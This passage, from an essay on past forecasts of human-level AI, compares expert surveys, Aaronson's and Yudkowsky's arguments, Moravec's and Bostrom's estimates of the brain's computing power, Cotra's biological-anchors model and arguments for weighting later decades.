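| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 21% | 63% |
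| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 23% | 63% |
| Müller and Bostrom: most cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 19% | 65% |

The typical respondent therefore put between 14% and 30% of the probability inside the window and between 44% and 68% beyond 2040. At AI@50, where people chose a period, 7% of respondents chose one that ended by 2031 and 81% said after 2056 or never. Most experts thought human-level AI was possible but unlikely within the window. The surveys support giving more weight to the later years, but not 2040 as a latest date. The AGI-09 respondents, for instance, gave 10% to the years up to 2020 and about twice that to the 2020s. Much larger surveys from 2016 onwards at first gave later dates, but by the time of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) the date for a 50% chance was earlier again, at 2047.

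### Aaronson's objection

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, expected a much longer wait than most of the people in these surveys. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) answered Kurzweil's book with an argument from his own field. He did not spend his time on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always quickly find one, because "vastly easier prerequisite questions" were still open. Researchers who face such a question should look for easier ones that have to be answered first, and until they have answered those, they cannot usefully estimate how long the hard one will take. Even the best earlier mathematicians, for example, could not have said when Fermat's Last Theorem would be proved.

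Aaronson said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He had worked on machine learning and robot football, and he saw exciting progress but nothing close to repeating a billion years of evolution. He also thought a field could be succeeding even if it would not reach its final goal within our lifetimes.

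The last step is weak, because someone who can't see how far away the goal is can't know that it is centuries away. Yudkowsky made this reply, the best one, in the comments. He wrote that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, and that people mistake this feeling for knowledge that the solution is distant. Aaronson answered that AI, like cancer, was a problem with "a million little keys", not one that a single discovery would unlock. That is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't establish how slow. He also didn't describe anything that would hold the research back, whereas the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen did in 2011, when he argued that the brain gets harder to understand as research advances.

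The two men returned to the subject in a 2009 video discussion, transcribed in MIRI's *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*. Aaronson now said "a few thousand years", but added that he was unsure even of the order of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that someone that uncertain should expect the remaining work to take about as long as the work so far, which meant another fifty to sixty years. Aaronson conceded that his number mostly reflected how hard the problem felt.

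Yudkowsky's rule doesn't favour the window either. Its simplest form puts the chance of success in the next t years, after T years without success, at t ÷ (T + t). If T is the 53 years from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 to 2009, the chance is 28% by 2030 and 37% by 2040, not far from the answers of the most cited AI authors.

In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson accepted the criticism, saying that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He added in his defence that Yudkowsky had expected someone to find a key to AI, whereas the advances came from making neural networks larger. By September 2026 Aaronson thought the Singularity had already started (*The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, 2026). Two months later, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and one of the easier prerequisite questions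 in his analogy. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he notes that researchers had considered it a "warmup" for the harder problem since the late 1970s. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

Yudkowsky's 2008 reply only countered an argument for a late date, but Hanson (2008), in *Aaronson on Singularity*, gave an argument for an earlier one. He agreed that hand-written AI was far off but thought that people would probably be able to copy a whole brain into a computer within about half a century, which points to the 2050s. William Newman, another commenter on Aaronson's post, argued for an even earlier date. He guessed, from the number of genes that control the layout of a baby's brain, that a machine able to learn like a baby need be no more complicated than the Unix operating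 system. He also observed that designers usually catch up within about ten years once affordable hardware exists, and that few interesting AI programs would have run on computers built more than a decade before them. If Moravec was right about the computing power of the brain, the hardware would arrive by about 2018 and the AI by about 2028.

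## How did computing power point to 2010 to 2030?

Newman's date of 2028, like most dates from around 2000, began with an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Computing power was the one ingredient of AI with a long and regular record, so people could extend the graph and read off a year. To do this, a forecaster needs to know how many operations per second a brain performs, how many a given sum of money buys today, and how fast that second number doubles. Then:

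years to wait = doubling time × log2(ops needed ÷ ops the money buys today)

Because of the logarithm, large errors in the brain estimate cause only modest errors in the date. If a brain does ten times as much computing as the forecaster thought, computing power has to double another 3.3 times, which takes five years at one doubling every 18 months. A thousandfold error moves the date by ten to fifteen years. Forecasters who disagreed widely about the brain could therefore still agree on a twenty-year window. The sum of money enters the formula in the same way, and it turned out to matter more than the brain estimate.

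### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec began with the retina because it is a part of the brain whose job people understand, and because robot vision programs already did a similar job. In Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the calculation goes as follows. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina does the work of

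10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops. This ratio is rough, since Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres at least 30,000 times as large. But a factor of three shifts the forecast by only two or three years.

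A more serious assumption is that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 ops allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He concedes that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such programs existed for edge detection, but nobody knew how to write them for planning or language.

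Moravec checked his figure for the brain in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply the equivalent of one thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and one tenth or one thousandth would have sounded just as plausible. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so a computer with that much memory would run at about 100 million MIPS. This agrees with Moravec's figure, but only because he assumed one byte per synapse.

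To get a date, Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy this much power. In 1997 a personal computer provided a little over 100 MIPS, so computing power per dollar had to grow about a millionfold, which takes 20 doublings. One doubling every 12 months, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, gives 2017. One every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s, gives 2027. He gave the date as "in the 2020s".

### Bostrom's estimate from the synapses

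Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his low estimate and got his high one by counting signals. He took 10^11 neurons with 5 × 10^3 synapses each, and assumed that each synapse carries about 100 signals a second and each signal about 5 bits:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 ops

He put the result at 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need the duplicates. He also saw no reason to think the retina was more wasteful than the cortex. The cortex is probably more wasteful, because evolution has had longer to refine edge detection than abstract thought. If so, Moravec's method overstates what a whole brain needs.

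The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Extending that figure at his two doubling times gives these dates:

| Brain estimate (ops) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | Start of 2004 | Start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | Spring 2015 | End of 2023 | 2015 to 2024 |

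His high dates therefore come from the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. The 2008 date is a year later than his own inputs give, but the difference hardly matters.

These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom expected leading AI laboratories to get equally powerful machines up to ten years later, depending on funding, which puts usable hardware anywhere from 2004 to about 2034. He also thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had little predictive value more than fifteen years ahead, or after about 2012. By his own standard, then, the trend can support only the low estimate's date. For the later dates, 2015 and 2024, he had to rely on the general optimism of chip engineers.

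### One estimate, two prices

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine needed 10^13 operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quotes this forecast in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

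Both dates use the same brain estimate and the same trend, and differ only in price. Ten million dollars is 10,000 times as much as a thousand, and prices must halve 13.3 times to fall that far, which takes twenty years at 18 months per halving. On this calculation, the width of the window comes from uncertainty about how much anyone would pay for an artificial mind, not from uncertainty about the brain.

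Moravec thought nobody would spend much on a computer to imitate a human. In 1998 the best supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that on one imitation human when real ones were plentiful and cheap. Past spending on AI computers supported his view. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) reports that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because spending on each machine fell as fast as the price of computing, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

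Moravec's threshold of $1,000 is still hard to defend. Grace (2015), in a post on the price of brain-equivalent hardware, calculates that a $1,000 machine that works forty hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour. If it can replace a person who earns $50 an hour, it is worth about $1 million. Employers would therefore start buying when such a machine cost about $1 million, a price the trend reaches about a decade before it reaches $1,000. Moravec also expected large computers "at the factory" to train robot minds, which manufacturers would then copy into many cheaper machines. This weakens his case further, because a very expensive training computer makes sense if its owner can sell thousands of copies of the result.

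### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives his own account of thirty years of revisions.

| When | Brain estimate (ops) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About twenty years later |
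| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The first estimate came from comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. The second came from scaling up a figure for the retina by the number of neurons. The third scaled it up by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The second estimate is hard to reproduce. By the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 10^12 rather than 10^13, so the estimate must be based on other counts or include an allowance.

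Between 1974 and the late 1990s, his expected date moved from about 1984 to about 2030, mostly because he assumed smaller and smaller budgets. He had first hoped for an effort like the Apollo programme, then for one on the scale of a weapons laboratory, and finally settled for ordinary customers. At one doubling of computing power every 18 months, the rate he had found in 1974, cutting the budget from $3 billion to $1,000 adds about 32 years. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold, which adds only ten years.

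Moravec's texts are not entirely consistent. Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, and his 2004 account both state that *Mind Children* promised humanlike performance in a $10,000 computer, but the sentence Christiano quotes gives the price as $1,000. The preface also puts humanlike competence in $1,000 machines forty years away, in about 2038, although a paper he had written a few months earlier puts the hardware in the 2020s. The later date may include time for the software. By 2009, according to Grace, he thought another 20 or 30 years were needed because cost reductions had slowed since 1990. In 1998, however, he had described the 1990s as a time of record acceleration.

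### Yudkowsky's 2021

Yudkowsky's calculation uses the same method. In November 1996, aged 17, he posted to the Extropians list about an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" (the post is Yudkowsky (1996), *Sites*). In a passage quoted in the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, he takes the then-current speed and doubling time of computers and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and reports that "the numbers match in: 2021".

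The quotation leaves out the three inputs. They may have resembled Bostrom's figures, since 10^17 ops with a doubling every 18 months gives the end of 2021. The quotation may also date from after 1996, because a commenter on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no version of the essay older than one updated in 2000. Yudkowsky certainly held a similar view by 1999, when he named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

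The ending concerns what happens after the numbers match. If people take two years to double the speed of computers, then AIs of human ability will also take two years at first. But the new computers make the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The series has a finite sum, so on paper computers become infinitely fast four years after AI reaches human level. AI Impacts lists 2021 as Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity, but the essay's wording better fits 2021 as the year hardware matches the human brain. In that case the Singularity would follow in 2025, provided that the software was ready at once. The series also assumes that thinking time is the only limit on chip design, but factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, however fast the designer thinks.

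Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Yudkowsky recalls asking him, at a talk in about 2004, how Moore's law could continue at its old pace for decades after machines matched people. Kurzweil replied that faster research by AIs was what would maintain that pace. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was treating the graph as the cause of progress, when it only records what human researchers have achieved.

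### Did the hardware arrive on time?

On the whole it did, and the supercomputers came early or on schedule. *Mind Children* expected 10^13 ops for $10 million before 2010. By Moravec's account, several supercomputers exceeded that in the early 2000s, and Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million from 1,100 Macintosh computers. (Yudkowsky's 2021 essay dates this milestone to 2008, which is several years too late.)

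In the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005, Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10^17 in 2020. These dates, too, are all within the ranges that Bostrom's inputs give. From the end of 1997 to 2020 the record doubled about every 15 months, midway between his two rates. Growth then slowed, and the record only quadrupled between 2020 and late 2024.

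Prices are harder to judge, because chips now perform many more operations at low precision than at high precision, and nobody knows which kind a brain's work corresponds to. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at about $2,000. It performs about 10^14 operations a second at 32-bit precision and up to 3.4 × 10^15 at a very low precision that is enough for some AI programs. At that price, $1,000 buys between half and seventeen times Moravec's brain estimate, five years before his date of about 2030. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 operations a second in 2023, about twelve times what it buys with this card even at the lowest precision.

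Hourly rents are a better guide to what an employer would pay. Grace found that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour in 2015. She observed that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. Hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 cost about $1,000 an hour. A 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom on copying whole brains into computers gave three much higher estimates, for simulations of increasing detail. Hardware for these would have cost from $100,000 to a trillion dollars an hour. Grace expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, which would bring all three down to $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055.

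Prices have since fallen more slowly than Grace's trend implied. In 2025 cloud companies rented out Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. That is about 40 times cheaper per operation than in 2015, whereas the trend implied about 300 times. Even so, the computing power in Moravec's estimate for the brain now rents for less than 30 cents an hour, and that in Kurzweil's for $20 to $30, which is less than many office workers earn. The hardware can still be called too expensive only if human-level AI needs as much computing power as Bostrom's upper bound or a detailed brain simulation.

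Moravec was most wrong about how much buyers would spend on computers for AI. He expected researchers to wait for cheap machines, as they had for thirty years, but companies began to spend on a scale he had stopped hoping for in the 1970s.

### Does enough hardware produce intelligence?

Before any of these estimates existed, researchers were already arguing about whether AI needed faster computers. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and supervised Moravec there, argued in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought AI needed a million times more computing power, which seemed absurdly pessimistic to researchers with 1 MIPS machines.

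*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is the fullest criticism of Moravec's method, and in it Yudkowsky also criticises forecasts he made as a teenager. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. The growth of computing power can be plotted as a smooth curve, but nobody can plot the growth of knowledge, and almost nothing is known about how much computing power each level of knowledge would require. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls while the supply of computing power rises, so at some point the supply must meet the requirement. Measuring the brain gives the requirement for one design, produced by evolution, and doesn't show when human engineers will reach that point.

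He is still confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could succeed with less computing power than the brain uses, partly because neurons are much slower than chips. But the first builders will not be that skilled, and they might need far more.

Yudkowsky argues that comparing the resources used by brains and computers proves nothing. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We reject that comparison because we know how differently brains and chips use energy, and he thinks we would also reject the comparison of operations if we knew how differently they compute. The analogy works well against a bare count of synapses such as Bostrom's. It is less fair to Moravec, who measured the computing power a working program needs to do the same job as a known piece of brain tissue. There is no such conversion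 for watts. The weakness in Moravec's argument is that it extrapolates from edge detection to everything else the brain does.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a dialogue and made up the lines of its Moravec, who predicts strong AI for 2010. Several readers objected in the comments. Christiano could find no such forecast in *Mind Children* and took the book to mean something like 2010 to 2030, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo found that the book predicts human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years, or by 2028, and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. The pseudonymous writer Gwern added that in 1998 Moravec treated cheap hardware as a precondition, after which the research could really begin. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998, once the earlier prediction looked less likely. The objectors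 read the text more accurately, but the main argument still holds, since a precondition doesn't fix a date either.

Carl Shulman, another AI forecaster, defended the use of computing power on different grounds. He argued that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Studies that try to separate their effects tend to find that hardware contributed more to progress. Faster machines also let researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better methods. In his view, forecasters should therefore use all the inputs but give the most attention to the one that changes most.

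Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that even a constant number of researchers produces new algorithms every year. She asked whether any amount of computing power would let a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Mark Xu suggested that the two sides could both be right, because each algorithm improves with more computing power up to some limit, and new algorithms mainly raise that limit. On this view, progress follows improvements in hardware as long as researchers keep finding the next algorithm soon after machines can run it.

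Computer chess gives some evidence for this. Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that title with about 50 times less computing power, and modern hardware would have made the win well over 1,000 times cheaper. By this measure, hardware contributed more. But the old software basically can't reach the 2015 standard of play on any machine. Hardware's share of the progress therefore depends on whether it is measured by reaching an old level of ability or a new one, and forecasts of human-level AI are about reaching a new one.

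### Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the most elaborate successor to these calculations. Moravec and Bostrom had asked how much computing it takes to run a mind. Cotra asked how much it takes to train one, which is a total number of operations and not a rate. On Moravec's estimate, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first thirty years:

10^14 ops × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 operations

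OpenAI used about that many operations to train GPT-3, which was far below human level. Either Moravec's figure is too low or machines learn less from each operation than children do.

Cotra therefore combined several reference points, which she called biological anchors. They included the computing a person does in a lifetime, the computing all of evolution took, and the computing needed to train a brain-sized neural network with 2020 methods. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on her work for its central estimate of 10^36.5 operations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Cotra then estimated how fast the supply of computing would grow, based on spending, chip prices and better algorithms. She forecast "transformative AI", which she defined by its effect on the economy. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave it a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052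 and almost 80% by 2100. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds her figure of 15% by 2036.

Yudkowsky thought this repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He noticed that the median was about thirty years away, as Platt had joked that AI forecasts always are. He also disputed Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a fixed task every two or three years. He calculated that, if this were true, someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched the Go program AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power, which he did not believe.

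Six years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compared the model with what had happened. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, and so had foreseen the boom in giant data centres. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source had found that the computing needed for an old image-recognition test halved every 16 months, and she had assumed slower progress than that. She had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

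The growth rate of computing makes a large difference to the date. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023 and got a median of 2043, expected the effective supply of computing to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to 10^36.5 requires a 10^13.5-fold increase. That takes 24 years, until 2044, at a steady 3.6-fold a year, and 13 years, until 2033, at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own median is later partly because she did not expect growth to stay so fast. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's fuller model, the median came out at 2030.

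A calculation from computing power thus arrives, by a very different route, at 2030, the last year of the old window. This does not independently confirm Moravec's or Vinge's forecasts, because Crox used growth rates that nobody had in 2000 or even in 2020. The date can also differ substantially with the method, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. The review describes an alternative by the research group Epoch AI that leaves biology out and uses the measured performance of neural networks to derive an upper limit on the training required.

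Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a change of method too drastic to be called "algorithmic progress", because AI has kept improving fairly smoothly with computing power. He credits Yudkowsky with a simpler argument for a date before 2050, that either the existing approach would work sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would get impatient and find another. Yudkowsky was also right about which part of the forecast would go wrong. The forecasters predicted the hardware well in 1988, 1998 and 2020, but the error that moved Cotra's date by some twenty years was in the growth of knowledge, for which she had no good graph.

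## Why put more of the probability in the later years?

Hardware alone gives little reason to expect human-level AI in the 2020s rather than the 2010s. BlueGene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, so if that estimate was right and nothing else was missing, human-level AI could have arrived in any year after that. Few of the early forecasters explained why the hazard rate should rise, but their writings and some later ones contain five reasons: AI researchers get fast computers late, software and brain science take longer than hardware, AI needs several things at once, research effort and tools keep growing, and people underestimate how long projects take.

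### Waiting for affordable computers

Bostrom allowed AI researchers up to ten years to catch up with the best supercomputers. He didn't derive that figure, but falling prices suggest a similar one. In 1997 the US government had a $94 million supercomputer on order for its nuclear weapons programme, designed to perform 3 trillion operations per second. If computing power per dollar doubles every 12 to 18 months, an equally powerful machine would cost about $90,000 to $900,000 ten years later, which an AI laboratory might plausibly pay.

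With the full delay, Bostrom's low estimate of the brain's computing power gives 2014 to 2018, and his high one gives 2025 to 2034. The delay therefore removes the earliest years of the forecast and extends it beyond 2030.

However, the wait for hardware could have ended in any year when someone decided to pay for it or found a way around the price. Bostrom wrote that laboratories would get the machines sooner if funding agencies came to appreciate what human-level AI could do. He also described a project to get 10 trillion operations per second, over six times what the fastest supercomputer of the time managed, from a hundred thousand volunteers who would install a screen saver on their home computers. Brain simulations should be fairly easy to divide up in this way, though he did not allow for this when he estimated his dates.

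### Waiting for brain science and software

In 1997 Bostrom made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough for programmers to build a machine that works on the same principles as the brain. Such a machine would not require a complete understanding of the brain. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and that researchers would soon have much better tools, such as electrodes that record from many neurons at once, improved scanners and drugs that act on a single type of receptor. Earlier in the same paper, however, he suggested that this knowledge might be available by 2004 to 2008.

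A date of 2012 is also not very late. Brain science would have delayed AI by a few years if Moravec's estimate was right and laboratories got their computers promptly, but it would cause no delay if the brain needs as much computing as Bostrom's high estimate, because the hardware would then arrive last.

Other authors thought software would take longer. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientist David Waltz predicted in 1988 that human-level hardware would exist in 2017 and that human-level AI might take another twenty years, until 2037. Sutton, whose median date was 2040, thought there was an even chance that the software would arrive within a decade of sufficient hardware.

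In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference, gave a forecast with a range so wide that its middle date depends mostly on how the forecaster spreads probability within it. He expected the first stage, a general theory of intelligence, to take one to fifty years. A machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in some technical professions would take ten or fifteen years more, so the full range runs from 1996 to 2050. The middle of that range is 2023, which seems to support the 2020s. Someone who thinks about the first stage in multiples might instead choose seven years as its middle value, because seven is seven times one and fifty is about seven times seven. The middle date is then about 2004.

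Paul Allen gave a reason to expect slow progress in brain science, where Bostrom and Waltz had only guessed at a number of years. In a 2011 reply to Kurzweil, written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, he described a "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more kinds of detail that need separate theories, so each advance takes more work. Kurzweil had assumed that the understanding needed for software grows exponentially. If Allen was right, the tools improve exponentially, but much of the improvement goes into problems that nobody had known about.

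Bostrom had already suggested that builders may not need most of this detail. The cortex seems to start out as a fairly general-purpose learning mechanism. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. When people blind since early childhood read Braille, the visual cortex can help process what their fingers feel. If experience produces most of an adult brain's structure, engineers need only a few learning rules and a suitable starting layout. Bostrom admitted that the approach would be much harder if each mental skill relied on its own complicated inborn circuitry.

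Allen's argument also supports moving most of the probability beyond 2030, rather than from the 2010s to the 2020s, because he was arguing that progress would be too slow for a Singularity even by 2045. It applies only to AI that depends on understanding the brain, so it doesn't apply to machine learning programs that can be built without knowing how the brain learns.

### Several requirements at once

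Bostrom's route to AI needs fast hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial network and a rich supply of sensory input. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input in 1997, so three requirements remained. AI can't arrive until all three are met, and even if each is as likely to be met early as late, the last will usually be met late.

As an illustration, suppose that each requirement is equally likely to be ready at any time from the start of 2005 to the start of 2030, and that the three are independent. By the start of 2010, five of the 25 years have passed, so each requirement has a 20% chance of being ready. By the start of 2020 the chance is 60%. The chance that all three are ready is:

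by 2010: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

by 2020: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

That leaves 78.4% for the 2020s, almost four times as much as for the 2010s. This is the most convincing of the five reasons because it favours the later years without assuming that progress is slow, though it does depend on independence.

The *Frequently Asked Questions* of The Uncertain Future, a website that calculated AI forecasts from visitors' estimates, gives several reasons to doubt that such requirements are independent. Society as a whole may progress faster or slower than expected, which would affect all of them, and a forecaster who is too optimistic about one technology is probably too optimistic about the others. A working copy of the brain would also need both more computing power and better brain science if it had to include every neuron than if a coarse copy were enough.

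Bostrom's 2005 postscript shows how much the level of detail in a brain simulation can affect the computing power it needs. The Blue Brain project set out to simulate a small, rat-sized column of cortical circuitry in great detail, which implied that simulating a whole human brain that way would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

If supercomputer speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months from the 2005 record, they would reach that level only between 2022 and 2030. Learning enough about the brain to fill in the details of such a simulation would probably take longer as well.

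The table compares several versions of the calculation. In the fourth row, the three requirements are equally likely to be ready on the same date or on independent dates.

| Assumption | Before 2010 | 2010s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Two independent requirements | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Three independent requirements | 0.8% | 20.8% | 78.4% |
| Three requirements, partly correlated | 10.4% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
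| Three separate routes, each with three independent requirements | 2.4% | 49.4% | 48.2% |

Correlation between the requirements weakens the late weighting, but removes it only if they always become ready together, which gives the same figures as a single requirement. Alternative routes have a larger effect. Researchers might copy the brain's principles, scan a brain and simulate it, or design a mind from theory, and human-level AI arrives when the first of these routes succeeds. With three independent routes, the late weighting disappears.

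The calculation also assumes that every requirement will be ready by 2030. If each could be ready any time up to 2040, the same method gives about 8% to the 2010s, 29% to the 2020s and 64% to the 2030s. Needing several things at once favours the end of whatever period the forecaster chooses, but it can't justify the choice of period.

People still use this kind of argument. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes asking forecasters separately about each missing ability, such as generating creative ideas.

 

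*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* guesses that most people would then give later dates for AGI, and adds that researchers have worked on many of these problems for decades. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, appeared in the early 1990s. But if the two ways of asking give different dates, the later one isn't necessarily better. *The Uncertain Future* points out that a mismatch shows only that at least one of the estimates is wrong. A list of missing abilities can mislead if one advance supplies several of them together.

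### Growing effort and better tools

A larger group of researchers should be more likely to find a missing idea in any given year. Bostrom expected the number of researchers and their budgets to grow, because every step towards human-level AI would bring large commercial or military rewards. Better tools should raise the chance further. Legg argued in 2009 that each discovery about the brain leaves AI researchers with fewer designs to consider. If there are 1,000 plausible designs and researchers can test ten a year, they have a 1% chance of finding the right one in the first year. If brain science then rules out 900 of the designs, the chance rises to 10% with no increase in effort.

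Failure has the opposite effect, since the longer people try without success, the harder the problem probably is. In 2020, 64 years after the Dartmouth conference, a contributor to *Forecasting thread AI timelines* estimated the chance of AGI within t years as t ÷ (T + t), where T is the number of years people have already tried. This gave a 25% chance within 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. Under this rule, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, falls from 1 in 65 in the first year to 1 in 129 after another 64 years of failure.

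Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy combines the two effects by measuring past attempts in research effort as well as in years. If T and t in the same rule stand for amounts of effort, researchers have a 50% chance of success by the time they have done as much work as everyone before them. If the total amount of work done doubles every ten years, the hazard is 50% in every decade, and a constant hazard makes the first decade the most likely. Even rapid growth in effort, if it is steady, therefore only offsets how much past failures lower the odds. Putting more of the probability in later decades requires growth that speeds up, or a reason to ignore the failures.

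Bostrom offered a reason to ignore the early failures. He argued that AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s had computers about as powerful as an insect's brain, so they would have failed even with good ideas. We can therefore learn little from their failures about what researchers can do with enough computing power. This is a fair point, but it makes human-level AI in the near future more likely without making the hazard rise over time. If the count of failures restarts when adequate hardware arrives, the rule gives a high hazard in the first years after that and a lower one later. The contributor to the 2020 thread also considered the possibility that the machine learning methods of the time could scale up to AGI. Research on those methods had surged only since 2012 or 2013, and if they could scale that far, the middle half of the probability might fall between 2028 and 2045.

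### Allowing for overruns

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a tendency the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. If a researcher in 2000 planned to build human-level AI in ten years, and such projects take one to three times as long as planned, the researcher would finish between 2010 and 2030. Correcting for the fallacy only moves the forecast later, because hardly any large project finishes far ahead of schedule.

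Bostrom noted in 1997 that many long-time AI experts were wary of underestimating the difficulties again. But The Uncertain Future advises overconfident people to widen their ranges, which adds probability to both earlier and later years. It also advises against naming a later date just to be safe, since caution is a reason to change one's actions rather than one's beliefs.

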